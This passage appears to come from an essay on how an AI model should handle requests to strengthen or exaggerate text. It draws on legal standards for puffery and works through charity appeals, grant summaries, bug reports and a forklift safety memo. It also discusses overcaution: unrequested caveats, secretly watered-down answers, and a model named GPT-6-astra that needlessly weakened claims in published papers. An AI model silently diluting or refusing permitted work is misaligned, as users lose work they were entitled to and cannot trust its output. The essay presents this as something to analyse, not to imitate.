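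But the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact to a court, and require them to disclose a binding legal decision that directly opposes the client's position if the other side has missed it. An opponent also challenges their argument in front of a judge. Most documents that people ask a model to strengthen aren't subject to similar checks. If a charity overstates a need, for example, no opponent writes to its donors to dispute it. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports making strong arguments, but not stating false or unsupported facts.

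Defenders can also say that users are responsible for what they publish. This is largely right, and Askell and Carlsmith agree that causing harm directly is generally worse than helping someone else do it. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends.

Responsibility depends on knowledge, however. We would blame a politician for repeating a figure that an aide had said was wrong, but if the aide had put an invented figure in the speech and not said so, we would mostly blame the aide. Users can check a draft themselves, but if they had to check every sentence closely, the model would save them much less time. If the model points out the doubtful sentences, it is fair to hold the user responsible for keeping them.

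A more serious objection is that a model that weakens every strong sentence is paternalistic, because it treats adults as unable to choose their own words. Both companies worry about this. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary caveats, unrequested moral lectures and secretly watered-down answers among the ways Claude can be overcautious. OpenAI counts it as a violation if a model asks a user for an ethical justification before writing a business plan for a tobacco company.

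Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, though, and a limit on inflated claims mostly protects other people. A model that declines to tell donors that the collection is damaged is no more paternalistic than a builder who refuses to leave out a fire door. When the user is the person at risk, the model can inform them without overriding their choice. In the October 2026 Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but should not act as though the user had already changed their mind.

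The best argument against restraint is that the model may be wrong about the evidence, since it sees only a draft and the user may have years of records. The fundraiser might know that water has ruined three paintings and not have mentioned it. When GPT-6-astra weakened the claims in published papers, doctoral students who checked the changes agreed that some were unnecessary. Silently weakening a true claim also makes the text less accurate. This is a good reason to ask about a claim or flag it, rather than confidently correct it, when the missing evidence may exist.

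### What the law treats as harmless exaggeration

Advertising law has long separated deception from harmless boasting, which lawyers call puffery. "The best coffee in the world" is puffery because nobody could measure it and no sensible customer would rely on it. "Contains half the caffeine of ordinary coffee" is a factual claim, so the seller needs evidence for it.

An English case from 1892 shows how detail can turn an advertising claim into a binding promise. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and announced that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. When a customer, Louisa Carlill, fell ill and asked for the money, the company argued that the offer was mere puff. The court rejected that argument, partly because of the deposit, and ruled for Carlill.

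Context also affects whether a slogan counts as a factual claim. In 2000 an American appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But the chain had also used it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's, and in that setting customers could take "better" as a factual claim. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

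Opinions can mislead too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered statements companies make to investors when selling shares. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer may mislead investors, even if it is sincere, because they will assume the opinion has a reasonable basis. The same reasoning applies to certainty in other texts. Adding "we believe" to an unchecked claim doesn't help much if readers will assume that someone has checked it.

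The legal line between puffery and checkable fact works fairly well for novelty and general praise, but badly for severity. "A fresh approach" is puffery, while "the first trial in children" is a fact that someone can check. "A grave danger" is as vague as "the best coffee in the world", but people who read it in a safety notice may stop using the product, and they would be right to take it seriously. Vague language is harmless only where readers have learned to ignore it. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly judges advertisements by how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand them.

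### Four questions about a sentence

The arguments above suggest four questions that a model, or a user reviewing its draft, could ask about any sentence that a request for impact has made stronger:

- **Checkable facts:** Has the change added or altered something that evidence could show to be wrong?
- **The user's knowledge:** Does the user know that the sentence goes beyond the evidence?
- **Readers' expectations:** Will readers take the sentence as a statement of fact?
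- **Stakes:** What could people lose if readers believe it?

If the stronger wording changes no checkable fact and readers will discount it, the model should write what the user wants. If the sentence makes an unsupported factual claim and the user may not realize it, the model should tell them. This adds one line and takes nothing away from the user. If readers will rely on the sentence and someone could lose a lot, the model should leave it out even when the user knows it is overstated, because the user's knowledge doesn't protect anyone else.

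The hardest cases are those in which the user knows the claim is false and little is at stake. A school might want a poster to say that over 100 people came to last year's quiz, when 80 did. A strict view of honesty would rule this out. On a view based on harm, the model would only need to point out the correct number and let the school decide. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would consider how trivial the harm is, while under OpenAI's rules the answer would depend on whether the school had explicitly asked for a false number.

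The first question also needs care, because a text can mislead without changing any fact. Answering it means reading the whole text and asking what a typical reader would conclude. That depends on who the readers are, which users often don't say. A model can usually infer the audience from the kind of document, and can ask if the audience is unclear.

### Five requests for impact

An adjective that is harmless in one document can be misleading in another. The table gives examples for five kinds of text that people might ask a model to strengthen.

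| Text | Wording that readers will discount | Claim that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blurb for a novel | "Utterly gripping" | "Based on a true story" |
| Charity appeal | "Your gift means the world to us" | "£10 feeds a family for a week" |
| Summary of a grant application | "An exciting approach" | "The first study to test this" |
| Bug report for a reward | Almost none | "A critical vulnerability" |
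| Safety memo to a board | "I urge you to act" | "An accident is inevitable" |

A book blurb is the easiest case, because readers know that publishers praise their own books, and a disappointed reader loses only the price of a paperback. A model can call a dull thriller unforgettable without misleading anyone. It still shouldn't invent a prize or sales figures, since readers would believe those.

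Readers of a charity appeal expect emotion, but they can't check the charity's records. Suppose a food bank helped 400 families last year and 30 of them said they had skipped meals. "Parents in our town are going without dinner so that their children can eat" would be powerful, but the food bank would need to know that this is why they skipped meals. The appeal can safely say "Some families in our town are skipping meals", but not "Four hundred families are starving", even if that raises more money. The model also has no basis for a figure such as £10, so it should ask for one or leave a blank.

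For the grant summary, what the applicant knows matters most. Reviewers have read hundreds of applications described as exciting and probably ignore the word. But they may rely on "the first study to test this", because few have time to search the literature. The applicant may have searched it thoroughly, so the model should keep the claim if it is already in the draft and point out that it needs a search to support it. The model should not add such a claim itself. An unfounded "first" can also lead reviewers to turn down a more careful applicant.

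The bug report leaves the least room for exaggeration, because CVSS ties each severity word to a range of scores. The correct score for the online shop flaw described earlier was 3.5, and "Critical" starts at 9.0. Calling the flaw critical is a factual error, even if the reporter sincerely believes it, and wastes the maintainers' time. The model can still help the reporter make a strong case by describing what an attacker could do, stating what the reporter's test showed, and listing further consequences separately as untested.

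In the safety memo case, the user has a good motive. The board may leave people in danger if it ignores the memo, but believing an exaggerated version may lead it to take money from a more serious risk elsewhere, so overstating a danger is not always prudent. The model's exact response matters a lot because the board will act on the details.

### Four responses to one memo

Suppose a warehouse has 60 forklifts. Mechanics have inspected 20 and found worn brake hoses on 3. Staff use the other 40 every day. In March, a forklift slid on a wet floor and hit a rack, but nobody was hurt and its brakes were in good order. The safety manager wants the board to pay for the remaining inspections, so they give a model these facts and ask it to "make this impossible to ignore, and tell them that brake failure is inevitable."

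| Response | What the draft says about the risk | What the model tells the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | "Brake failure is inevitable, and one of our own staff will pay the price." | Nothing |
| Strengthen with true points only | "We found worn brake hoses on 3 of the 20 forklifts we inspected. Our staff are driving the other 40 today, and nobody has checked them." | Nothing |
| Comply and mark the overstatement | The same as the first draft | "The inspections don't show that brake failure is inevitable." |
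| Decline the sentence | The same as the second draft | "I left out 'inevitable' because the inspections don't show that." |

If the model complies fully, the manager gets the requested sentence but isn't told about the problem. The manager may know that "inevitable" is too strong, but probably hasn't noticed that the model also predicted an injury. A board member who asks for the basis of either claim will get no good answer, and may then also doubt that the hoses are worn.

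The draft with only true points is probably more persuasive than it looks, because it is specific and the board can act on it. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring GPT-4o to tell the truth made it only slightly less persuasive when it argued for the side with better evidence. The manager's evidence is good enough because the board only needs to decide whether to inspect 40 forklifts.

The model could strengthen the draft further by estimating how many of those 40 forklifts have worn hoses. At the rate found so far, about 6 would. This assumes that the first 20 forklifts are typical. If the mechanics started with the oldest ones, the true number is probably lower. Even with a typical sample, 20 inspections are so few that the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15. "Several more may have worn hoses" is a fair summary.

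True statements can mislead when combined. For example, if a forklift failed to stop on a wet floor and hit a rack, a model could write, "In March, one of our forklifts failed to stop and hit a rack. We have since found worn brake hoses on three others." Both sentences are accurate, but together they suggest that bad brakes caused the crash. The model should mention the wet floor or leave the crash out.

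This response has another weakness when the user has asked for a specific sentence. The manager told the model to write "inevitable", and it wrote something else without saying so. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to act as a conscientious objector who is open about any part of a task it isn't doing. If the manager had asked only for a memo that was impossible to ignore, the true points would have fulfilled the request and the model would have had nothing to explain.

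Marking the overstatement respects the manager's judgement and works well if the manager has evidence that the model hasn't seen, such as a mechanic's opinion that the hoses will fail within weeks. But the warning reaches only the manager, not the board, and a busy manager may copy the memo without reading the note below it. Placing the mark inside the text, as in "brake failure is inevitable [evidence?]", makes the sentence much harder to send by accident, though a manager who wants to keep the claim can delete the mark.

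Declining only the unsupported sentence protects the board and shows the manager what is missing. It is less intrusive than refusing the whole request, and the manager can still add the word "inevitable" themselves. But if the model is wrong about the evidence, it has withheld a true and important warning. It can reduce this risk by asking for the basis: "If a mechanic has told you when the hoses are likely to fail, I can add that." A mechanic's estimate would also alarm the board more than the word "inevitable".

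For this memo, declining to write the sentence seems best, because the manager asked for it explicitly, the board will rely on it, and the true points are already strong. For the grant summary, marking the claim is better, because the applicant is more likely than the model to know whether the study is the first. For the blurb, the model should comply. In most everyday requests, where the user wants impact but hasn't asked for a specific exaggeration, true points are enough, provided that someone checks the impression they leave.
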